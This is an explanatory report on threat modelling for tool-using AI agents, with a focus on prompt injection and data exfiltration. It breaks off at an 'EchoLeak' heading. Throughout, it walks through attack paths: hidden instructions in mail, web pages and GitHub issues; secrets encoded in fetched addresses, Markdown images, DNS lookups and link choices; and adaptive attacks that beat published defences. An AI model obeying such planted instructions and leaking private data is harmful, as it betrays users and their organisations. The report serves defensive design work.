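# Threat modelling for AI agents that use tools, and the paths by which data leaks out

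## What an agent with tools is, and what a threat model describes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The agent acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. An agent with access to a company's mail and files can pass private data to outsiders or do things nobody approved. This can happen because an attacker has tricked the agent or because it has made a mistake.

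Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* defines it as "a structured way to identify, analyze, and prioritize risks early". The practice is older than language models. It began with ordinary software, where programmers decide in advance what the program does next, and some of its methods depend on that.

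### The agent loop

The running example is an office assistant that can read the user's inbox, search the company's files, fetch web pages, run code, keep notes and send mail. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment walled off from the rest of the company's systems. The sandbox starts with network access but no secrets, such as passwords, keys or company documents. The user types a request to find a supplier's latest quote and send a colleague, Dana, a summary.

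The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model has available when it chooses its next step. At first, this is the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model then emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the inbox tool with the search term "quote". The call is only text and has no effect until the software parses it and runs the search. The software then appends the supplier's email to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The model might next call the file search to find last year's price, and after that the mail tool. The loop ends when the model replies to the user without making another call.

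OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way. As InfoQ (2026) describes it, the agent runs whichever tool the model's output calls for, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The user sees one request and one answer, but between them the model makes a long series of choices, many of them based on text that its earlier choices brought in.

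Without tools, the user becomes the model's "hands" and carries out its suggestions one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). This is slow, but the user also checks each step, mostly without noticing. Tools remove that check unless someone deliberately restores it. Google's *Focus on Agents* gives the example of an agent that shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike", an error that in a chat window would only put the wrong name on the screen.

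Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Outside programs called MCP servers offer the tools, and the AI application, called the host, connects to as many servers as its user likes. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the host merges the tools from all connected servers into one registry for the model. When the model calls a tool, the host intercepts the call, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the conversation. The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and use them based on its own reading of the context. The same page recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the interface design to the application's developers.

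Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This protects the servers from one another, but it does not separate their results once those results reach the model, where they all share one context.

### Whose words the model reads

By its third pass through the loop, the office assistant's context contains text from at least four sources: the operator, the user, whoever wrote the tool descriptions, and the supplier. The user has the authority to direct the assistant, but the supplier does not. Software can label the passages, and developers can train a model to favour some labels over others, but nothing inside the model enforces this difference in authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December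 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the model's input so that the model follows them over those of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model, for example to persuade a chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the agent will read, without needing access to the system itself. David C describes a recruiter's model that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. Indirect injection is the greater worry for the office assistant, because its user has little reason to attack their own mailbox,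 while anyone who knows the user's address can send a message to it.

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, and that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. This is an expert's judgement rather than a proof, but a threat model has to make some assumption. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, assumes that the language model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

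Security engineers met a similar problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it and destroyed the billing records.

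The compiler had permission to change that file, though the customer did not. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources and "no way to keep them apart". His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer could then give the compiler only permissions that the customer already had.

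David C aptly calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output at different points in its code, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each, but a model has no separate points where this could be done. When the office assistant reads the supplier's email, it holds the user's authority over mail and files, and it may use that authority to carry out the supplier's request. A designer should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. This is somewhat pessimistic, since injections often fail, but it is a good starting point.

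### Sources, sinks and stores

Describing the office assistant precisely requires a few terms. The trust boundary separates the parties and components that act for the user from all others. An untrusted source is a tool or input whose content an outsider can influence. A private source returns data that outsiders should not see. A sink is a tool call or displayed output that can carry data across the trust boundary. A store is anything the agent writes that it or someone else can read later. Exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it.

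| Tool | Untrusted source? | Private source? | Sink? | Store? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Yes, anyone can write to it | Yes | No | No |
| Search files | If outsiders can share or edit files | Yes | No | No |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | No | Yes, the requested address can carry data | No |
| Run code | If the code downloads anything | Not at the start | Yes, through the network | If files persist in the sandbox |
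| Keep notes | Once the notes contain outsiders' text | Once they contain private data | No | Yes |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes | No |

Several tools play more than one role, and some change roles while the agent runs. The inbox alone supplies both hostile text and private data. If the assistant also has any sink, it meets all the conditions for data theft: untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out.

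### Failure modes and attack paths

A failure mode is a way the system can cause harm, with or without an attacker. An attack path is a sequence of steps that leads from something an attacker controls to a harm the attacker wants. For example, sending a confidential file to someone who should not have it is a failure mode. One attack path to it starts with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the email, follows the instructions to search the user's files for salaries, and emails them to the attacker. The same failure can happen without an attacker if the user asks the assistant to send a file to Mike and it picks the wrong Mike.

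Google draws a similar line between malicious and accidental "rogue actions". Microsoft points out that an agent acting across business workflows can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions were too broad or its boundaries unclear. A team that blocks one attack path has not removed the failure mode, because many other paths may lead to it. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, organised its April 2025 taxonomy for agents by failure mode. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the team wanted a shared vocabulary for threats that did not fit existing frameworks.

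### What a threat model contains

A threat model lists the assets to protect, the possible attackers, the entry points they could use, the trust boundaries between those entry points and the assets, and the harm a successful attack would do. For agents, Dehghantanha's list of assets includes the sensitive data the agent can reach, the credentials it holds, the machines it runs on and the integrity of its behaviour. The attackers include people who prompt the agent directly, people who control content it will read, suppliers of tampered components, insiders, and anyone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. The office assistant's entry points are mostly ordinary ones, such as an inbox, a web page or a shared document.

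The best-known threat-modelling method for ordinary software came from Microsoft. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* traces the company's first written version to a 1999 internal document by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder. In the version he describes, engineers draw the system, enumerate threats, choose mitigations and check the result. The drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows processes (running code), data stores, external entities such as people and other systems, and arrows for the data that moves between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries between parts that operate at different levels of privilege.

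To enumerate threats, the engineers go through the diagram with a checklist called STRIDE. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines its six entries:

- spoofing: making false claims of identity
- tampering: changing data without authorisation
- repudiation: doing something and then denying it
- information disclosure: leaking sensitive data
- denial of service: crashing or overloading a system
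- elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have

Some entries apply only to certain parts of the diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, check processes against all six entries. They check data flows and data stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and external entities for spoofing and repudiation. Their worked example is a system that collects sales figures from laptops over the internet. For the arrow from the sales force to the collection server, they ask who could alter the figures on the way, who could read them, and who could block them on the last day of a quarter.

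A big advantage of this approach is that people who are not security experts can use it, because they have a diagram and a checklist to work from. Shostack reports that the usual advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, and compares it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef.

### Which assumptions fail

An arrow in a data-flow diagram stands for a flow that somebody programmed. The sales server always writes to its database because its code specifies that flow. In the office assistant, the model determines at run time whether the contents of an email go into a summary, a file search, a web address or a message to a stranger. An accurate diagram therefore has arrows from every tool to the model and from the model back to every tool. This makes it nearly useless for deciding where to look for threats, a problem that flow graphs try to solve.

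The checklist also relies on the assumption that software won't treat data as instructions. Microsoft observes that traditional software treats untrusted input as data, while an AI system receives conversation and instructions in a single stream. The malicious email in the earlier example came from its stated sender and arrived unaltered, so nothing on the checklist would prompt an analyst to suspect it. The analyst could still file the attack under elevation of privilege, since the sender ends up using the assistant's rights.

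Analysts also tend to check a system part by part, but Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show that components safe on their own stay safe in combination. Agents normally combine components. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes this point about access control, which typically judges one request at a time, from one identity, with no memory of the session. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be allowed, yet doing one after the other can exfiltrate data. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reach the same view in a March 2026 blog post on tool annotations, the labels servers use to describe how their tools behave (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They attribute risk to the session rather than to any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

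Finally, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence that the agent will pass it again. This variability also makes the traditional practice of multiplying a harm's severity by its likelihood less reliable. Microsoft notes that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment.

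*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much the older methods miss. The researchers applied three threat-modelling methods, all adapted for AI, to a real company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They compared the results with a list of the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security community. The method built on STRIDE produced nothing that matched prompt injection, even though its designers had added several attacks on machine learning to the checklist. The other two methods flagged prompt injection in all four of the AI-aided processes. None of the three identified "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than is safe. The study covers only one system, and the researchers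 matched threats to categories themselves, conservatively, but one would expect these methods to miss risks that come from what the model is able to do.

STRIDE still works well on the ordinary software around the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applies it to the source code of OpenClaw, software that runs agents on a user's own machine. The paper finds three boundaries at which the software takes in something it does not control and turns it into something privileged. For each, it identifies what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits in between. These details point to particular code that a programmer can inspect and repair. An analyst can examine the office assistant's mail tool in the same way, though there the component in between is the model.

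## Why untrusted text, private data and a way out together allow theft

The office assistant can read hostile mail, search confidential files and write to strangers. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name and defines it as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker.

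People often use the trifecta as a checklist. It is more useful as an argument, because one can test its premises:

1. An outsider can place text in the agent's context.
2. The model sometimes obeys that text.
3. Private data is within the agent's reach.
4. Some of the agent's output reaches the outsider.

If all four conditions hold during the same run, the outsider can steal the data. Willison's trifecta leaves out the model's obedience to the outsider's instructions, which he assumes. Whoever sets up an agent can choose its tools and data, but can do little about this obedience except switch to another model.

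Theft by injection requires all four premises. Without the outsider's text, the agent receives no instruction to steal. If it has no private data, it may obey but has nothing worth stealing, and if the outsider can't read any of its output, they can't get the data. Other leaks can happen without all four premises, as the email to the wrong Mike shows.

The three capabilities are not quite enough for theft. The model must also follow the thief's instructions, and there must be a route from where the agent reads the data to an output the thief can see. If the mail tool can write only to Dana, the assistant does communicate externally in some sense, but a thief who cannot read Dana's mail gains nothing. If an agent has all three capabilities and such a route, only the model's refusal prevents a theft.

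### Which tools complete the set

The assistant has six tools, but an attacker needs only two of them to steal data. The inbox contains both untrusted text and private data, so an attacker can combine it with any tool that sends data out. Page fetching can both bring in untrusted text and send data out, so an attacker only needs to combine it with a source of private data.

| Tools switched on | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out |
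|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox, send mail | Inbox | Inbox | Outgoing mail |
| Inbox, fetch pages | Inbox or page | Inbox | Requested address |
| Inbox, run code | Inbox | Inbox | Sandbox's network access |
| Search files, fetch pages | Page | Files | Requested address |
| Search files, send mail | Only if outsiders can share or edit files | Files | Outgoing mail |
| Inbox, search files | Inbox | Both | None, except perhaps the displayed reply |

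A reviewer could easily miss the risk of combining file search with page fetching, since neither tool sends messages in the ordinary sense. Suppose the user asks how a supplier's prices compare with last year's, and the supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to look up the old contract and then open a web address with the contract's figures written into it. When the agent opens that address, the attacker's server receives the figures as part of the request, even if the user has switched off the mail tool.

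Sometimes a single tool is enough to make theft possible. If the user pastes a confidential draft into the request and asks the assistant to check its facts online, the private data is already in the context, and fetching pages both brings in untrusted text and provides a way to send data out.

The condition that data has a way out is therefore easy to meet. Willison calls the possible exits "almost limitless", including a loaded image and a link that the user clicks. His list of products in which this kind of attack worked has fourteen entries between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, and he adds three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit, presumably because they could not stop the model from obeying malicious instructions. When a user connects tools from several suppliers,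 no single vendor controls the combination, so nobody can close the exits for that user.

### Who plants the instructions

If an agent reads email, outsiders can clearly place text in its context. Until recently, most of the evidence on whether they actually do so came from researchers.

Some people do plant prompt injections on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched a repository of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, mainly static sites such as blogs and forums. Many of the injections it found were pranks, such as invisible instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted to steer AI summaries of their own pages, which Google considers benign, though the same technique could easily serve worse purposes.

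Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, reports that on closed forums, criminals have begun advertising tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, from about $150 a month. In one test, a harmless-looking non-disclosure agreement contained an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address, though Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process text in that part of the file. The calendar version looks more worrying because some calendars add invitations automatically. An assistant that summarises the week's meetings may read the instructions even if the user never opened or accepted the invitation.

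This is evidence that tools are being sold and tested, not that thefts have occurred. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted in November 2026 that Proofpoint had still not established wide exploitation. The one case of real use that Proofpoint cites is a scam page, found by the security team Unit 42, with text meant to get it past AI systems that review advertisements. A threat model should assume that such attackers exist, but nobody can yet say how common they are.

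### How often models obey

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. The rate means little without the type of attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat gives an example from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

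Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety document published with the model in September, gives the most detailed recent figures. Some of the results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. For the benchmark, the firm selected 1,804 injections that worked across many models, covering 37 scenarios. Other results come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains by trial and error. Anthropic ran some tests both with and without probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

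| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts | Success without probes | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and graphical interfaces | Fixed attacks from competitions | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding | Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger version of Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
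| Graphical interfaces | Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Attacks first developed against an older Claude model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

In the browser test, the safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the competition benchmark, none of the attacks on ordinary tool use succeeded within 15 attempts. This is a very good result, and the one closest to the office assistant's situation. Against the stronger coding attacker, however, the same model failed at least once in nearly every scenario. The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore greatly reduce the risk from a single attempt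 but do rather little to stop an attacker who can make two hundred.

Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target works and risks discovery with every attempt. But an attacker who writes to many people gets many attempts without targeting anyone twice. Anthropic points out that someone can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that email would hijack about one agent on average, if the rate carried over to real mailboxes.

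Rival models did worse on the competition benchmark. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most had failure rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison is a little uneven because Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's general misuse classifiers and the others through their public services, which may or may not have included safeguards.

Other developers have published less. In a comparison from around June 2026, VentureBeat found only one score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors (links to outside services), and no injection results in Google's documents for Gemini 3. OpenAI then added results for GPT-5.6, in which direct injections rarely succeeded but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).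 Buyers comparing the three companies' models have no common test for which all three report their own results by number of attempts.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks shows how well it handles attacks that people have already tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested what happens when attackers know about a defence and keep working to beat it. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output). For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

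Their automated attacks share a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the promising texts to write the next batch. In some versions a language model rewrites the candidates, and in others the attacking model also learns from its scores.

The Prompt Sandwiching defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of the request. Another defence, Spotlighting, uses special markers to show the model which text to pay attention to. A standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. It often found texts that presented the malicious action as a step the agent must complete before it could do the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's task does nothing to stop such an attack,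 and may even help the attacker.

Detectors, which are separate classifiers that read incoming text and flag injections, did little better. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four they tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes about a policy or procedure, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

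A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted content and not from the user. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. An attacker who had that information could instruct the model not to make the malicious call when summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%.

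The researchers also organised an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

These attackers could use as much computing power as they liked and, in the detector tests, could see the detector's confidence scores. A stranger with an email address has neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker, and did not estimate the resources a typical attack requires. They still recommend detectors as a way to stop unsophisticated attempts using few resources. But the study gives reason to doubt that a defence that stops most known attacks will also stop new ones, which a vendor's claim about "95% of attacks" encourages readers to assume. Willison remarks that in web security 95% "is very much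 a failing grade".

### Whether better models will solve the problem

An optimist could reply, with some good evidence, that all this concerns weak models and that the premise about obedience will stop being true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan test, attackers beat that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Fable 5.1's 1.0% after fifteen attempts comes from a different test, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but progress is hard to deny. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios.

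The same model did less well two months later. In Anthropic's September tests, which used 110 browser environments, 2.09% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. On Gray Swan's benchmark, its failure rate after 15 attempts rose from the 2.0% that The Decoder reported to 4.8%, probably because the September version included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, although Anthropic had also changed how some requests passed to other models. An attack success rate of zero on this kind of test can mean that the test is out of date.

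Newer models are not always more resistant to injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers found Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Developers try to improve many things at once, and resistance to injection can get worse while something else improves.

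An attacker who targets Fable 5.1 may reach an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a classifier can redirect requests that look like risky cybersecurity work. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. The attacker hijacked none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is a good result for the new model, but a security team has to defend the whole product, which failed in 38 of 40 scenarios before Anthropic added the probes.

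It is also unclear how well the new model would resist an attacker who had practised on it. For the standard coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, which Nasr and colleagues would not call fully adaptive.

In 2026 research that Willison discusses in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models could not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input when tags marked the difference. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

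The problem may not be permanent. Better models make theft rarer, perhaps rare enough for an agent that handles nothing very valuable. But a measured rate is an average over the attacks included in the test, and an attacker can look for others. A team should therefore use the rates to judge how urgently a path needs attention, but still assume the path exists as long as the other three premises hold.

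### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously. A human has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find some other reliable check.

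The Rule of Two's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, which means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file, booking a flight or paying a bill. An attacker who wants to destroy the user's files doesn't need a way to get data out, so the Rule of Two covers that attack but the trifecta does not. The term "sensitive systems" likewise extends the private-data condition to include systems an attacker might want to control, as well as data they might want to read.

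Meta works through a similar email assistant. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. Removing B, by keeping it away from real data and systems, is safe but makes the assistant nearly useless. The remaining option, which looks like the least bad for most offices, is to restrict C by letting the assistant send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

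Meta uses the phrase "within a session" on the assumption that a new session starts with a fresh context, without any of an attacker's text from the previous one. This assumption fails if the agent saves notes in one session and reads them in the next, because the notes can contain that text.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The surrounding software must block every outbound channel before the first private read and keep them all blocked, because whatever the agent picked up on the web is still in its context. If the model decides when to switch, an injection could prevent the switch.

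An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's published diagram, which labels each overlap of two circles "Safe". That label is too strong, though Meta's own text is more careful. Suppose an assistant can read web pages and send mail from the user's address, but cannot read the inbox or the files. It has A and C. A hostile page could make it send fraudulent messages to other people in the user's name, without touching any private data. Meta could answer that the user's mail account is a sensitive system, which would give the agent B as well. The rule would then catch the case, but only because somebody remembered to count the account as sensitive. Much of the rule's protection depends on classifications like this one.

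An agent with A and B but not C can also do damage, because its user can act on what it reports. An injected email could make the assistant give the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the user might then pay the attacker. Meta classes misinformation in a response among the "lower consequence" outcomes of injection, but that label understates the harm in a case like this.

Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects to the other designs. It argues that removing A by accepting only trusted senders fails when a criminal takes over a trusted sender's account, which happens often, and that a user asked to approve each message may do so without reading it. Meta acknowledges the problem of careless approval and adds that the rule does not address ordinary mistakes by the agent or excessive privileges. The Rule of Two is best read as a minimum requirement. It is reckless to break it without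 supervision, but satisfying it rules out only one severe class of attack, and the others need separate defences.

### One server with all three conditions

In May 2025, researchers showed that a single, official MCP server could supply all three parts of the trifecta, though warnings usually concern users who combine tools from different places. The server connected agents to GitHub, where developers keep code in public or private repositories. In most public repositories, anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report. Developers propose changes through pull requests, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

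Willison explains that the server could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, access private repositories and create pull requests. An attacker could file an issue containing instructions in a developer's public repository. When the developer asks the agent to look through the open issues, the agent reads the attacker's text, follows the instructions to read the developer's private repositories, and copies what it finds into a pull request on the public one. The attacker can then read the pull request, as any visitor can.

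This sequence can succeed even when each of the server's functions works correctly. A developer would want the server to read issues, read code and propose changes, and has permission to do all three. The way out is a place on GitHub where the agent can write and the attacker can read. Because all the traffic goes to GitHub rather than to an address the attacker owns, a filter that looks for suspicious destinations would not flag it.

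The case also shows that classifying whole servers, or even whole tools, is too coarse. The same call to open a pull request exposes its contents only to colleagues if the repository is private, but to anyone if it is public. Likewise, reading an issue brings in untrusted text only if an outsider could have written it. To apply the Rule of Two here, a developer would have to divide the work by repository, for example by giving the agent access to the public repository in one session and the private ones in another.

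That fails when a public bug can be fixed only with knowledge of the private code, which is an ordinary situation. The agent then needs all three properties, and the developer has to approve what it writes. The approval request would show a pull request to the developer's own repository, from the developer's account, in answer to a bug report. The developer would have to read the proposed text closely to notice that some of it came from a private source.

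## How data leaves through API calls, links and displayed output

In the GitHub attack, the stolen data left in a pull request, which developers think of as a way to propose changes, not to send messages. Data can leave in even less obvious ways, either through tools that only read or, without any tool, when an application displays the agent's reply.

### What counts as a sink

A tool call or displayed output is a sink for a particular outsider if the model's output can change what happens and that outsider can observe the change. The same operation may not be a sink for someone else. For example, an email to Dana is a sink for a thief only if the thief can read it, perhaps because Dana's mailbox forwards everything to a private account that the thief has broken into.

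A tool that fetches web pages can send data to a thief even though it has no permission to change anything, as the supplier's page with the hidden instruction showed. A web search is less dangerous because the thief normally can't read the query. The search company can, which may matter for confidentiality.

Accepting a calendar invitation is also a sink, because the reply goes to the organiser, who may be the attacker. Even a yes or no reveals information about the user's files if an injected instruction makes the answer depend on them.

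An agent can also leak data by choosing between fixed addresses. Suppose the software lets the agent open only links that already exist on a page, so that the model can't write secrets into an address. An attacker's page could offer sixty links, ten for each position in a six-digit code. If the agent opens the six that match the code, the attacker learns all six digits, though none of the addresses contains the whole code.

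Whether a reply to the user is a sink depends on how the application displays it. Only the user reads a reply shown as plain text, but if the application turns image addresses into images, the reply can also send data to a stranger. A reviewer who looks only at the model and its list of tools will miss this. Google calls the display step "a critical security boundary" for this reason.

### The outbound channels

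| Channel | What carries the data | Who can read it | Must the user click? | Where traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that write | The call's arguments, such as a message body | Anyone with access to the mailbox, ticket, record or document | No, unless the software asks for approval | Tool log and the service's own log, as a normal action by the user's account |
| Pages the agent fetches | The requested address | The server's operator | No | Tool log, and the company's network logs if the agent runs on its network |
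| Links in a reply | The link's address | The server's operator | Yes, unless an application previews links | Saved reply and browser history |
| Images in a reply | The image's address | The server's operator | No | Saved reply and browser traffic, but no tool call |
| Name lookups | The name itself | Whoever runs the domain's name server | No | DNS logs, if anyone keeps them |
| Permitted domains | An address or content on a trusted service | Whoever receives what the service forwards, or can read what it hosts | Usually not | Traffic to a trusted service |

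Tools that write can carry the most data. Most of them work through an API, an interface that one program uses to request an action from another. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists this channel as AML.T0086 in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an attacker who causes sensitive information to be encoded in a tool's input and sent to a destination the attacker controls, as part of an action that looks normal. Examples include sending emails, editing documents, updating customer records and generating images or videos. The tool itself may be legitimate. MITRE also covers malicious tools, and cases in which a malicious tool changes the destination of a legitimate one that the user meant to use.

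A company may underestimate the risk from customer records because it regards its customer database as internal. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, against Salesforce's Einstein assistant. Bargury planted records in the database and waited for a sales representative to ask a routine question about recent cases. The attack then rerouted customer contacts through the attacker's domains. Data leaves only after such an edit, when employees write to what they think is the customer's address.

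When the agent itself fetches a web address, the company may have no record of the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it had access to a user's Gmail and the web. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that included that information. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the provider's servers, monitoring on the user's browser and the company's machines could miss it.

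An agent can leak data through images in its displayed replies. Many chat applications interpret replies as Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a web address with some punctuation around it becomes an image. The browser requests the image as soon as it appears, and the request sends whatever data the model wrote into the address. Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks* traces the technique to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated it against a Bing agent. Other page elements also load automatically, and PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* lists embedded frames and background images set by style rules.

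Before most connections, a computer uses DNS to translate a name, such as a website's, into a numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, which forwards it to the domain's name server unless it has the answer stored. An attacker who owns a domain can run its name server and read every new name that anyone looks up under it, so stolen data can be sent as the first part of a name. The data arrives even if a firewall then blocks the connection, as long as the lookup gets through. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, used this channel to get data out of the code sandbox in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents.

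### EchoLeak

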